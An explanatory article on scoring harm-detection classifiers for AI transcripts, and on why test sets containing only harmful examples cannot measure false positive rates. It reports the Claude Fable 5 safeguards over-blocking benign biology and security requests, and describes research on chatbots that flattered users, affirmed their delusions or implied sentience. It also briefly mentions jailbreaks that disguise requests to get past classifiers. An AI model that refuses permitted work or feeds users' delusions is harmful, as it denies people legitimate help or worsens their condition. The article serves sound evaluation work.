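# Measuring false positive rates when every test transcript is labelled positive

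## How a harm-detection classifier is scored

A harm-detection classifier checks a transcript of an AI model's work for a particular harm, such as help with a cyberattack. The transcript may record a conversation between a person and a chatbot, or a run of an agent, which is a model that works through a task in many steps using tools such as a web browser. AI companies run these classifiers on their products' traffic, and researchers use them to search large collections of transcripts for misbehaviour. A classifier can fail by missing a harmful transcript or by flagging a harmless one. Measuring how often it flags harmless transcripts requires a test set that includes some, and not all test sets do.

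Several kinds of system can serve as a harm-detection classifier. A trained filter is a usually small model that has learned from labelled examples. A prompted language model receives a written description of the harm along with the transcript and returns a verdict. A probe is a simple statistical model that takes as input a larger model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text. Any of these can give a transcript a score, say between 0 and 1, with higher scores for transcripts that look more harmful. The operator then picks a threshold, and the classifier flags every transcript that scores above it. A prompted model that answers only yes or no also has a threshold, in effect, but it is set by the wording of the instructions and is harder to adjust.

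The effect of an error depends on how the operator uses the flags. Some flags stop the reply or send the request to a weaker model while the user waits. Others are raised afterwards and put the conversation in a queue for a human reviewer, who can overrule a wrong flag, though the review takes staff time and reduces the user's privacy. An operator may also use flags only to estimate how common a harm is across all traffic. Any single flag then matters little, but a low, steady rate of wrong flags inflates the estimate.

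### Four outcomes and five rates

Suppose a tester has 200 transcripts whose true labels are known. In 100 of them, the positive transcripts, the model helps someone write malware. The other 100 are benign. The tester runs a classifier over all 200 with a threshold of 0.5 and sorts the results.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive transcripts | 90 true positives (TP) | 10 false negatives (FN) | 100 |
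| Benign transcripts | 8 false positives (FP) | 92 true negatives (TN) | 100 |
| Total | 98 | 102 | 200 |

The terms can be confusing. "Positive" on its own describes what a transcript contains, but a "false positive" is a benign transcript that the classifier flagged. Five rates can be calculated from the table.

| Rate | Formula | In the example | Transcripts it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, or true positive rate (TPR) | TP / (TP + FN) | 90 / 100 = 90% | Positive only |
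| False positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | 8 / 100 = 8% | Benign only |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 90 / 98 = 91.8% | Both |
| Prevalence | (TP + FN) / all | 100 / 200 = 50% | Both |
| Flag rate | (TP + FP) / all | 98 / 200 = 49% | All, with or without labels |

Doctors call a test's recall its sensitivity and 1 − FPR its specificity. The American biostatistician Jacob Yerushalmy introduced both terms in 1947.

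Recall depends only on the top row of the table of outcomes, which counts the positive transcripts. If the tester replaced or removed the 100 benign transcripts, recall would still be 90%. The FPR depends only on the bottom row, so changing the positives wouldn't affect it. This means that the tester can't calculate either number from the other, and can't measure the FPR on a test set without benign transcripts.

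Precision draws on both rows, which makes it depend on how many transcripts of each sort the tester happened to collect. Let the tester add 900 more benign transcripts, of which the classifier again flags 8%. Recall and the FPR stay where they were. But there are now 80 false positives beside the 90 true ones, and precision drops from 91.8% to 52.9%. (Real traffic is usually far more lopsided than this, with worse consequences for precision.)

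People often use "false positive rate" loosely to mean the share of flags that are wrong. That share is 1 − precision, and its denominator is the number of flagged transcripts, whereas the FPR's denominator is the number of benign ones. In the original set of 200, the two figures are close, at 8.2% and 8%, only because the tester collected equal numbers of each class. In the enlarged set, the FPR is still 8%, but 47% of the flags are wrong.

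The flag rate ties the others together:

flag rate = prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × FPR

With the example's numbers, the flag rate is 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.49. This is very close to the true prevalence of 50% because the classifier's ten misses and eight false positives almost cancelled. An operator who uses the classifier to count harmful transcripts might mistake this match for accuracy, but the errors would not nearly cancel in traffic with a different mix of harmful and harmless transcripts.

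### Moving the threshold

The operator can choose another threshold, which changes the classifier's recall and FPR. Suppose the scores of the original 200 transcripts are distributed as follows.

| Threshold | Positives flagged | Benign flagged | Recall | FPR | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 70 | 1 | 70% | 1% | 98.6% |
| 0.5 | 90 | 8 | 90% | 8% | 91.8% |
| 0.2 | 99 | 40 | 99% | 40% | 71.2% |
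| Below every score | 100 | 100 | 100% | 100% | 50% |

Lowering the threshold can only add flags, so recall and the FPR each rise or stay the same. At the lowest threshold in the table, the classifier flags every transcript and has perfect recall. A recall figure therefore means little without the FPR at the same threshold.

How low to set the threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.2 catches nine more harmful transcripts and flags 32 more benign ones, so on this set the change is worthwhile if a miss is more than about 3.6 times as bad as a false positive (32 / 9). Deployed traffic has a different mix of harmful and benign transcripts, which changes the required ratio. With 1,000 benign transcripts for every harmful one, a miss would have to be about 3,600 times as bad, which is a high ratio but not an absurd one for some harms.

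Changing the threshold doesn't change the scores. If a harmless question about vaccines scores higher than a disguised request for a weapon, no threshold can flag the request without also flagging the question. Only a better classifier, one that ranks the two correctly, can improve recall and the FPR at the same time.

### What a false positive costs: Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, Anthropic publicly made this trade with Claude Fable 5, a model whose cybersecurity and biology abilities it considered dangerous if misused. Separate classifiers monitored the conversations. When one triggered, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user received a notice of the switch.

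Anthropic set its cybersecurity classifiers to block some requests it knew were likely benign, a practice it called a safety margin. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a range of requests, from clearly harmful ones, such as a request to build a chain of software exploits, to ambiguous ones, such as a search for vulnerabilities that might serve attack or defence. The classifiers block both groups. The safety margin extends the block to requests that are probably benign but have a small chance of being harmful, so only requests that look very clearly safe get through. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. It expected the extra false positives to annoy people, but accepted them so that it could offer the model's other abilities widely.

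The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a safeguard. Disguising a request lowers its score. If the threshold is far below the scores of truly harmful requests, a weak disguise won't lower their scores enough to get them through. The first requests to get through will be those in the margin, which are probably harmless. Anthropic says the margin can be adjusted, and that a wider one brings more false positives but more assurance that the classifiers will catch harmful requests.

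Whether a block counts as a false positive depends on who writes the labels. A security tester working with a client's permission will call it a mistake when Fable 5 passes their search for vulnerabilities to the weaker model. Under Anthropic's scheme, the request was ambiguous and the block was intended. The choice of label changes the rates even if no flag changes. If five of the eight false positives among the 200 transcripts at a threshold of 0.5 are ambiguous requests that a stricter policy would label positive, relabelling them lowers the FPR from 8% to 3.2% (3 of 95) and raises recall slightly to 90.5% (95 of 105).

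Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards triggered, on average, in less than 5% of sessions. This is a flag rate, so it counts attackers whom the classifiers stopped together with students whom they interrupted. It is also measured per session, and a long session gives a classifier many chances to trigger. If a classifier flagged each request independently with a probability of 0.1%, a session of 50 requests would have a 4.9% chance of at least one flag. An average over all sessions can also hide large differences between users, since most never ask about biology or security while some ask about nothing else.

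Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory for Genomic Medicine, wrote that the classifier treated the word "cancer" as a biosecurity risk, according to The Register's report *It blocked us at 'hello'* (2026). The same report quotes a bug report about a flagged session in which the user had typed only "hello", with no files or code in view. The technology site Silicon Canals objected that a model marketed for science could not explain what a prion is without handing over to a weaker model. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that even Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

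Anecdotes like these show that false positives happened, but they cannot give a rate because nobody collects the harmless sessions that passed without trouble. Measuring a rate requires a set of benign items chosen in advance. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* (2026) took them from MMLU, a widely used bank of academic exam questions, and defined the FPR as the fraction of these harmless questions that the classifier refused to answer. This is a true FPR because every item is benign, but a test with no harmful items cannot measure recall. The rate could also change if Anthropic retunes the classifier, even if the model stays the same. It is not comparable with the 5% figure, which is based on sessions of ordinary use, including harmful ones, rather than on exam questions.

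The blocks also kept outside testers from fully evaluating Fable 5, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* (2026), an article in the newsletter The Batch. The article's chart shows fallback rates that vary by benchmark, with a rate of 100% on ProgramBench. False positives can also cost users money, because Anthropic charges for certain requests that it blocks before any output appears, including those that trigger the biology classifier. It does this to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and only in the categories where its false positive rates were lowest as of September 2026.

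Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) acknowledges that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that this would produce many false positives, because it judged that misuse could be catastrophic. The classifier was therefore working roughly as designed when it flagged "cancer", but flagging "hello" was an error, if the bug report is accurate. Over the following weeks, Anthropic rewrote the rules that tell the classifier which content to block, added detailed exceptions for benign uses, and retrained it on new data. In the company's tests, biology queries then triggered about 85% fewer switches to the weaker model.

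Raising the threshold alone could have produced a drop of that size, but it would have lowered recall. Anthropic said that the new classifier was better at telling benign queries from dual-use ones, and that the company had verified that it would still generally trigger on harmful and dual-use research. If so, the scores ranked queries more accurately, which is a better improvement than a higher threshold. But the 85% is a change in the number of flags, and "generally" is not a recall figure. To tell whether the classifier had become better at ranking or only more lenient, a reader would need recall and the FPR for both versions, measured on the same positive and benign transcripts.

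## What a test set of only positives can and cannot show

A test set in which every transcript is harmful fills only the top row of the table of outcomes, so it can be used to measure recall but not the FPR. Adding more harmful transcripts or using a more sophisticated score does not make the FPR measurable, even indirectly.

### Why the false positive rate drops out

A likelihood is the probability of the observed data under some assumed values of the unknown rates. Values that make the data more probable fit it better. Suppose a classifier flags k of n positive transcripts and j of m benign ones, and that its verdicts on different transcripts are independent. Apart from a constant, the likelihood is

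TPR^k × (1 − TPR)^(n−k) × FPR^j × (1 − FPR)^(m−j)

On a single-class test set m and j are both zero. The last two factors then equal 1, which leaves

TPR^k × (1 − TPR)^(n−k)

When every transcript is positive, the likelihood is the same for any FPR from 0 to 1. Adding more positive transcripts makes the likelihood peak more sharply around the true recall, but it stays flat in the FPR. If someone's beliefs about the FPR are unrelated to their beliefs about recall, the test should leave their beliefs about the FPR unchanged.

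If many of the transcripts share a template, the verdicts on them will be correlated and the formula will be more complicated, but it will still describe only how the classifier behaves on positives.

Khan and Madden (2013) reach the same conclusion in *One-Class Classification*, a survey of methods that learn to recognise a class from examples of that class alone. They write that a tester with only positive examples can estimate true positives and false negatives, but "nothing is known about" false positives and true negatives. They conclude that estimating performance requires at least some data from the other class.

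Recall can put a limit on the false positive rate (FPR) if the tester assumes a link between the two. The mildest such assumption is that the classifier does no worse than chance, so its FPR is no higher than its recall. For a classifier with 95% recall, this rules out only FPRs above 95%. Stronger assumptions can produce useful bounds when the tester also has unlabelled traffic, but the information then comes from the traffic and the assumptions.

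### Two classifiers that the test cannot separate

Suppose a classifier flags 190 of 200 positive transcripts, for an estimated recall of 95% (95% confidence interval: about 91% to 97%). Here are two classifiers that could have produced this result.

Suppose classifiers A and B both flag 95% of positive transcripts, but A also flags 95% of benign ones, perhaps because it flags every transcript longer than a few words, while B flags only 1% of benign ones. Each has about a 13% probability of flagging exactly 190 of 200 positives, so that result is no evidence for one over the other. With 20,000 positives and the same share flagged, the 95% confidence interval for the true positive rate would narrow to between 94.7% and 95.3%, but the result would still not help distinguish A from B.

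They would behave very differently in use. Take 100,000 transcripts of traffic, of which 100 are positive:

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Positive transcripts flagged | 95 | 95 |
| Benign transcripts flagged | 94,905 | 999 |
| Precision | 0.1% | 8.7% |

Admittedly, no developer would ship classifier A, and anyone who tried it on a few ordinary conversations would notice its false positives. But that trial is an informal test on benign transcripts, and it catches only gross failures. It is much harder to guess whether a classifier's FPR is 0.1% or 5%. If one transcript in 1,000 is positive, a classifier with 95% recall would have a precision of about 49% at an FPR of 0.1%, but only about 2% at an FPR of 5%.

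Something close to this has happened with real classifiers. In *SimpleSafetyTests* (2023), Vidgen, Scherrer and colleagues published 100 short prompts that almost any chatbot should refuse, such as a request for bomb-making instructions. They meant the prompts for testing chatbots, but classifier developers also used them, with each prompt classified on its own. *WildGuard* (2024), which introduced the classifier of the same name, reports results on the set for several rivals. Aegis-Guard-Defensive caught all 100 prompts and WildGuard caught 99.

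The same paper then used each classifier as a filter on a chatbot, replacing the chatbot's reply with a refusal whenever the classifier detected harm. The test included 250 benign prompts in the style of jailbreaks. The chatbot refused none of these without a filter, 0.4% (one prompt) with WildGuard, and 16% (40 prompts) with Aegis-Guard-Defensive. Aegis-Guard-Defensive also let more attacks succeed, 12.4% against 2.4%, so it did worse on both measures despite being one prompt ahead on the all-harmful set. The benign prompts were hard negatives, so 16% is probably well above the rate for ordinary traffic.

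### How the usual scores behave

The table below applies common metrics to the 200 positives, of which the classifier flagged 190. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive transcript gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one, with ties counted as half. Cohen's kappa measures how much two sets of labels agree beyond what chance would produce.

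| Score | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.95 | All the correct verdicts are flagged positives, so accuracy equals recall |
| Precision | 1 | There is no benign transcript to flag wrongly |
| F1 | 0.974 | With precision fixed at 1, F1 is 2r / (1 + r), where r is recall |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 1 | Precision is 1 at every threshold |
| Specificity and FPR | Undefined | Both are 0 / 0 |
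| AUROC | Undefined | There is no benign transcript to compare |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | See the derivation below |

*Combining One-Class Classifiers via Meta-Learning* (2011) lists accuracy, precision, F-score and the area under the curve among the measures that nobody can compute from positive examples alone. The formulas for the first three do return numbers if the tester enters zero for the missing counts. But a zero for false positives normally means that the classifier made no such errors, and here the test set contains no negatives on which it could have made them.

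F1 is the most misleading of these because it appears to balance two kinds of error. On a set with only positives, it depends only on recall. It equals 2r / (1 + r), where r is recall, and this is higher than r for any recall between 0 and 1. *WildGuard* reports an F1 of 63.0 for OpenAI's moderation tool on SimpleSafetyTests. With F1 written as a fraction, recall is F1 / (2 − F1), or 0.46 here, so the tool missed more than half of the prompts.

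Some papers confusingly describe their F1 scores as "macro-averaged". Macro-F1 is usually the mean of the F1 scores for the positive and benign classes. On an all-positive set, the benign F1 is zero if the classifier misses even one transcript, because every "benign" verdict is wrong. A classifier with 190 of 200 correct would then have a macro-F1 of 0.487. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026) uses the term for a list of results that includes 99.5 on SimpleSafetyTests, which must be the F1 for the harmful class alone.

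Kappa fails in a more useful way. Its formula, as the documentation for scikit-learn's *cohen_kappa_score* gives it, is

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement to expect if each set of labels were assigned at random with its own frequencies. The true labels are all positive, so the classifier agrees with them whenever it flags, and p_o = r. By chance, both labels would be positive with probability 1 × r, and both benign with probability 0 × (1 − r). These add up to p_e = r. The numerator is therefore r − r = 0, and kappa is exactly 0 for any recall below 100%. At 100% recall the denominator is zero as well, and kappa is undefined. A kappa of zero would normally suggest a useless classifier. Here it is a property of the test set, and classifiers A and B would both get it.

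Many researchers calculate such scores with the Python library scikit-learn, which warns about only some of these cases. Since *Version 1.6* (2024), its AUROC function returns "nan" (not a number) with a warning if the labels contain only one class. The kappa function does the same when the classifier flags everything, although *Version 1.9* (2026) lets the user choose a number to return instead. Accuracy, precision and F1 involve no division by zero here, so scikit-learn returns 0.95, 1 and 0.974 without a warning. A script that averages each score over many benchmarks and skips missing values would therefore leave out the single-class set's AUROC but include its F1.

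### Why such a set rewards over-flagging

A classifier that flags every transcript, regardless of content, would have perfect recall, accuracy, precision and F1 on an all-positive test set, even though it would be useless in practice.

Any choice made on a test set of only positives leans towards a classifier that flags everything, even though nobody would choose one deliberately. If a developer tunes the threshold, the best results come from setting it below every score. If the developer is writing instructions for a prompted model, adding "when in doubt, flag" can only improve the results. Nothing in the test set would keep an automated search over thousands of possible instructions from settling on one that flags everything. When several models are compared, one that flags more of everything has an advantage over one that is better at telling positives from negatives.

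Testing only on positives probably affected a real design in *GLiGuard*. Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) built a small classifier that makes several judgements about a prompt at once, including an overall verdict of safe or unsafe and a category of harm. They compared using only the overall verdict with a rule that also flagged the prompt if the predicted category was anything but benign. The extra rule can add flags but never remove one.

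| Benchmark | Contents | F1, baseline | F1, with extra rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleSafetyTests | All harmful | 93.4 | 97.7 |
| HarmBench | All harmful | 95.8 | 99.0 |
| OpenAI Moderation | Mixed | 73.0 | 69.0 |
| Aegis 2.0 | Mixed | 85.7 | 85.2 |
| WildGuardTest | Mixed | 87.4 | 87.5 |
| Average of all five | | 87.0 | 87.7 |

Zaratiana and colleagues adopted the extra rule because it had the best average across the five benchmarks. The improvement comes almost entirely from the two all-harmful benchmarks, where a rule that only adds flags can't score below the baseline. On the three mixed benchmarks alone, the baseline averages about 1.5 points higher. The extra rule may still be the right choice for an operator who cares much more about misses than about false positives, but the five-benchmark average doesn't establish that because two of the benchmarks can't penalize false positives.

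The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) shows the same thing. It describes a family of classifiers from the Chinese developer Qwen that label a prompt safe, controversial or unsafe. Strict mode counts controversial prompts as unsafe and loose mode counts them as safe, so strict mode flags everything that loose mode does and more. For the largest model, strict mode caught 99 of the 100 prompts in SimpleSafetyTests and loose mode caught 95. But on ToxicChat, which consists of prompts from real users, strict mode had an F1 of 68.9 and loose mode 82.8. Loose mode doesn't always win on benchmarks that contain both harmful and harmless prompts (on Aegis, strict mode won by 91.4 to 76.0), because the benchmarks use different definitions of harmful. An all-harmful benchmark can't reveal that disagreement.

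Researchers still average scores from positive-only benchmarks with scores from mixed ones. Mohammad and Bayazıt compare classifiers by their average F1 over eight benchmarks, including SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench, which contain only positives. A classifier that flagged everything would get an F1 of 1 on those two.

Chatbots can also be tuned to reduce only one kind of error. Vidgen and colleagues put a general instruction to be careful and safe before each of their 100 prompts, and unsafe replies fell from 25% to 16%, averaged over 15 chatbots. They warned that the instruction might also make chatbots refuse harmless requests, and noted that their prompts did not test for this.

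A set of only benign transcripts has the opposite defect. It measures the FPR, as the exam questions put to Fable 5 did, but not recall, so a classifier that never flags anything gets a perfect score on it. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) gives a similar example, in which an anomaly detector can avoid all false alarms if its boundary is a ball large enough to enclose all the normal data.

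### What the set does measure

Recall on an all-positive set is a valid measurement, and testers should report it with its confidence interval. A classifier that catches all 100 prompts in SimpleSafetyTests has a 95% interval for recall of about 96% to 100%, and one that catches 99 has an interval of about 95% to nearly 100%. So the difference between Aegis-Guard-Defensive and WildGuard on that set could easily be luck.

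The estimate applies to harmful transcripts like those in the set. Vidgen and colleagues made their prompts simple and extremely unsafe, and acknowledged that real users may not often write such prompts. Recall is likely to be higher on these prompts than on disguised requests. Llama-Guard2, another classifier in *WildGuard*, caught 92 of the 100 prompts. When it served as the chatbot's filter, however, 53.1% of jailbreak attempts still succeeded.

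A bad result on a test set of only positives is more informative than a good one. A classifier that misses a third of plainly harmful prompts has a serious problem, whatever its FPR is. Vidgen and colleagues similarly say that their chatbot test has only "negative predictive power". A chatbot that gives no unsafe replies has passed a first check but may still have other weaknesses.

The misses are often the most useful result. *AEGIS* (2024) breaks down results on SimpleSafetyTests by area of harm and finds that the original Llama Guard marked as many as 25% of the prompts about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders as safe. The paper's further-trained versions were close to 100% correct in every area. A developer can act on that finding without knowing the false positive rate, for example by collecting more training data on self-harm. But each area has only 20 prompts, so 25% is five prompts,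 and the interval for the miss rate is roughly 11% to 47%. The further-trained versions could also have better recall partly because they flag more prompts of every kind, including safe ones, and a test set of only positives can't rule that out.

Whether a set has one class or two also depends on what the labels describe. All the prompts in SimpleSafetyTests are harmful, but not all the chatbots' replies to them were. Vidgen and colleagues collected 3,000 replies, and trained annotators judged 608 of them unsafe, so the five automatic filters they tested on the replies faced both positives and negatives. A filter that flagged every reply would have been right only 20% of the time, while the best of the five was right 89% of the time. The safe replies give an FPR for judging replies to harmful prompts, but not for judging ordinary conversations.

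### Calibration and convincing flags

A more sophisticated defence of an all-positive test relies on the classifier's scores. A classifier is calibrated if its scores can be read as probabilities, so 80% of transcripts that score 0.8 are positive. Someone might argue that a calibrated classifier already estimates its own false positives, because its scores give the chance that each flag is wrong.

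*Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) reviews positive-confidence learning, which uses only positive examples, each with its true probability of being positive. These are enough to express a classifier's whole error rate, including its errors on negatives. Among transcripts with a true probability r of being positive, there are on average (1 − r) / r benign ones for every positive, so each positive transcript can stand in for a known number of benign ones.

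Suppose the 190 flagged transcripts all had a probability of 0.95, and the ten misses all had a probability of 0.10. Each flagged positive stands for 1/19 of a benign transcript, so the 190 stand for 10. Each miss stands for nine benign transcripts, so the ten stand for 90. The classifier would flag 10 of the 100 implied benign transcripts, an FPR of 10%.

The estimate depends on accurate probabilities. If the correct probability for each of the ten misses were 0.01 instead of 0.10, they would represent 990 benign transcripts, and the FPR would be 1%. Such a small difference in ten scores changes the estimate tenfold. The method also can't account for benign transcripts that resemble no positive one, because nothing in the test set represents them. For example, a test set of only positives won't reveal that a classifier wrongly flags recipes.

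The tester would have to know already that the scores are calibrated, and an all-positive set can't show this. Every transcript in it is positive, including all those with a score of 0.8, so a well-calibrated classifier would look underconfident. The standard measures of probability forecasts are misleading here too. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) examines the calibration of several safety classifiers using the Brier score and log loss. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the label, while log loss penalises confident errors heavily. Lower is better for both. When all the labels are 1, the Brier score becomes the mean of (1 − p)² and log loss becomes the mean of −log p, where p is the predicted probability. A classifier that always answers 1 would therefore get the best possible score, zero, on both.

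Calibration measured elsewhere might carry over, but current classifiers give reason for caution. *Poly-Guard* (2025), a benchmark of safety classifiers, found no clear evidence that the probabilities language models assign to their verdicts were calibrated. It therefore used the plain verdicts instead, and reported the FPR alongside recall and F1 to reveal excessive flagging.

Every flagged transcript in an all-positive set really is harmful, so a reviewer who reads a sample of them, perhaps with the classifier's written explanations, will almost certainly find the flags convincing. This is a common reassurance, but it doesn't show whether the classifier would also flag harmless transcripts. A language model that correctly explains why a request for nerve gas is dangerous might write an equally fluent explanation for flagging a student's question about pesticides.

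Reading the classifier's explanations can still give a reviewer good reason to expect false positives. If the classifier flags a real bioweapons request and gives the word "cancer" as its reason, it will probably flag some benign requests from oncologists too. The reviewer would need benign transcripts to find out how many false positives there are.

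## How test sets come to contain only positives

Test sets that contain only positives usually begin as harmful transcripts gathered for another purpose. The same or other researchers later run a classifier over them because labelled examples of harm are scarce. The transcripts may come from people who report that a chatbot harmed them, testers who deliberately provoke the harm, or benchmarks that consist only of harmful requests. Research on chatbots that reinforce their users' delusions has produced collections of all three kinds, and it also shows that a collection can contain many benign messages but no benign users. Samples of transcripts that a classifier has already flagged are a separate problem.

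### Transcripts from people who report harm

Some harms are too rare to find by random sampling. OpenAI has estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, according to Santa Clara University. A researcher who drew 10,000 users at random could expect to find about seven of them, and would have to read thousands of other people's private conversations. Asking affected people to come forward is much more practical. The researcher advertises through support groups and journalists, receives conversations from volunteers, checks them, and keeps only those that show the harm.

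This is a sensible way to study what happened to the volunteers, but it excludes benign conversations. People whose chatbot use was uneventful have no reason to answer the advertisement, and the final check removes any benign conversations that do arrive. The volunteers are also likely to be severe cases, because someone has to notice a harm before reporting it. A classifier may have higher recall on their conversations than on the early or mild cases an operator most wants to catch.

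A report of harm may not involve the particular harm that a classifier is meant to detect. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) covers 185 reports, of which the raters judged 102 to show delusions. The other 83 could serve as negatives for a delusion classifier, but each describes someone whom a chatbot had apparently harmed in another way, so the FPR on them could be very different from the rate on ordinary users.

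### Behaviour that testers produce on purpose

When waiting for a harm to occur isn't practical, a tester can provoke it. The tester can instruct a model to misbehave, as METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, did for part of its transcript collection. The tester can also have a second model play a user who draws the behaviour out, run many such conversations, and keep only those that contain the behaviour. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) lists several tests of this sort, including one in which Tim Hua put leading models in conversation with simulated users who showed signs of psychosis.

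Testers who provoke the behaviour harm no real person, know what to look for, and need only computing time to produce more examples. A few dozen provoked transcripts may be enough to check whether a classifier can detect the behaviour at all.

A test set ends up with only positives when the tester discards failed attempts. These are harmless conversations produced with the same prompt and simulated user as the positives, so they could expose a classifier that reacts to the set-up. The transcripts that remain share traces of how the tester made them, such as phrases the simulated user often repeats. A classifier could get high recall by recognising those traces, and would then miss the same behaviour in real users.

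Provoked sets can also contain many items from the same conversation. In one study on the *DelusionEval* list, researchers used the history of a single simulated conversation to produce 200 test items. Those items give much less information about how a classifier would treat other conversations than items from 200 separate conversations would.

### Benchmarks made only of harmful requests

Benchmarks such as SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench test whether chatbots refuse harmful requests, so a harmless request, such as one for a cake recipe, would contribute nothing. Leaving harmless requests out saves money and makes the result easier to read, because a chatbot that complies with 20% of the requests then has a 20% failure rate.

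*The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) applies the same design to delusions. Its benchmark, psychosis-bench, has 16 scripted conversations of 12 turns each, in which a user develops erotic, grandiose or referential delusions (the last are beliefs that ordinary events carry a personal message). The researchers ran the scripts on eight models, for 1,536 turns in all, and had another model judge whether each reply confirmed the delusion, enabled harm or offered a safety intervention.

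These measures suit the benchmark's purpose, since every scripted user needs a chatbot that won't affirm their delusions. But a chatbot that treated everyone as delusional would also score very well, because none of the scripts follows a novelist inventing a messiah or a physicist with an odd but sound theory. If someone reused the user's side of the 16 scripts to test a classifier for delusional users, every example would be positive, and a classifier that flagged every mention of God or destiny could catch many of them.

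### The chat logs of 19 users

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, collected the logs of 19 people who had suffered psychological harm from chatbots, by their own or their families' account. Each log contains everything submitted for one user, which could be a single conversation or several hundred. The logs hold 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Some users answered a survey, and others came through the Human Line Project, a non-profit that supports people harmed by AI. The researchers left out logs that were not in English, were hard to parse, or didn't appear to show delusions.

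The researchers wrote 28 codes for things a user or chatbot might do in a message, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts or a chatbot claiming or implying that it is sentient. There were too many messages to label by hand, so they prompted Google's Gemini 3 Flash to score each message from 0 to 10 on each code, with the three preceding messages as context. A score of seven or more counted as a match for most codes, but the threshold was nine for codes about suicide and violence and for a few others. Each code therefore works as a small harm-detection classifier that labels individual messages.

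The logs are well suited to comparing messages. For example, they contain many messages that express romantic interest and many that don't, so the two kinds can be compared. On average, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages at the same relative position.

The chat logs that Moore and colleagues studied are poorly suited to showing what sets delusional conversations apart. On average across the 19 users, 65% of chatbot messages gave the user positive affirmation, but we can't tell from these logs whether GPT-4o praised other users any less. Moore and colleagues nevertheless call encouragement of grandeur, intimate language and misconceptions about AI sentience "hallmarks" of delusional conversations, without checking whether they are less common in other conversations.

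Elsewhere they are more careful. They say their goal is descriptive, "not to detect or classify delusional conversations in general", and warn that several of the codes also occur in conversations without delusions. Their limitations section mentions the small, self-selected sample and the lack of official diagnoses, but it doesn't discuss a comparison group. It recommends using the tool only for broad statistics or to filter messages before people read them. Yet they also suggest that companies could use the tool for real-time safety monitoring, while conceding that avoiding many false positives "remains a challenge". A company that did this would need a false positive rate for ordinary users, which the study can't provide.

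### How the researchers checked the labels

Moore and colleagues measured false positives for single messages. For each of the 28 codes, they took ten messages that Gemini had marked as matches and ten random ones, 560 in total. Three researchers labelled each message without seeing Gemini's label, and the majority label counted as the true one. Gemini's labels matched the majority's on 77.9% of the messages, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.566. The researchers agreed with each other only slightly more, at 0.613 on a similar measure, so some of Gemini's apparent errors are probably on messages that people could reasonably label either way.

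The overall figures hide a large difference between the two halves of the sample.

| Sample | True positives | False positives | True negatives | False negatives | Recall | FPR | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 280 random messages | 19 | 30 | 225 | 6 | 76.0% | 11.8% | 0.448 |
| 280 messages chosen as matches | 164 | 86 | 28 | 2 | 98.8% | 75.4% | 0.264 |
| All 560 | 183 | 116 | 253 | 8 | 95.8% | 31.4% | 0.566 |

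Only the random messages give a usable FPR. The other half was selected from messages Gemini had flagged, so almost every benign message in it is a false positive. The FPR in that half is below 100% because 30 of its messages fell below the final thresholds. The combined FPR of 31.4% therefore depends on how many flagged messages the researchers chose to include. Including them also raised recall from 76% to 95.8%, since Gemini had already caught most of the added positives. Kappa is also higher for the combined sample than for either half.

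The 11.8% rate has a 95% confidence interval of about 8% to 16% if the verdicts are independent. They may not be, because one user wrote or received 31% of all the messages in the study. The rate is also an average over 28 codes, and ten random messages per code are too few to estimate a rate for any single code. Gemini flagged 49 of the 280 random messages (17.5%), while the human majority found the behaviour in only 25 (8.9%), so estimates of how common a behaviour is could be about double what they should be for a typical code.

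For the two most sensitive codes, two of the researchers read every message that Gemini had flagged, and only the messages they confirmed were used in the analyses. They confirmed 69 of 81 flags for suicidal thoughts, a precision of 85.2%, and 82 of 133 for violent thoughts, a precision of 61.7%. The remaining 12 and 51 flags were false positives. If about half of the 391,562 messages came from users, the FPR was about 0.006% for suicidal thoughts and 0.03% for violent ones. More than a third of the flags for violent thoughts were wrong despite the low FPR because very few messages expressed such thoughts. The check doesn't measure recall, because the two researchers didn't see the messages that Gemini missed.

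### Messages, conversations and users

An FPR always has a unit, and whether the logs contain any negatives depends on which unit the tester chooses.

| Unit | Number in the logs | Benign examples | What a tester can estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message | 391,562 | Many for every code | Recall and FPR for messages from these users, once people label a random sample |
| Conversation | 4,761 | Probably many, but unlabelled | Neither, until someone labels whole conversations |
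| User | 19 | None | Recall only |

Suppose an operator wants to identify users who are becoming delusional and offer them help, so it flags any user whose chatbot has praised them in at least five messages. All 19 users in the logs meet this condition, so the rule has perfect recall on the logs. It would also flag almost everyone who uses a chatbot regularly, but the operator can't measure these false positives from the logs because they include no one who used a chatbot without harm.

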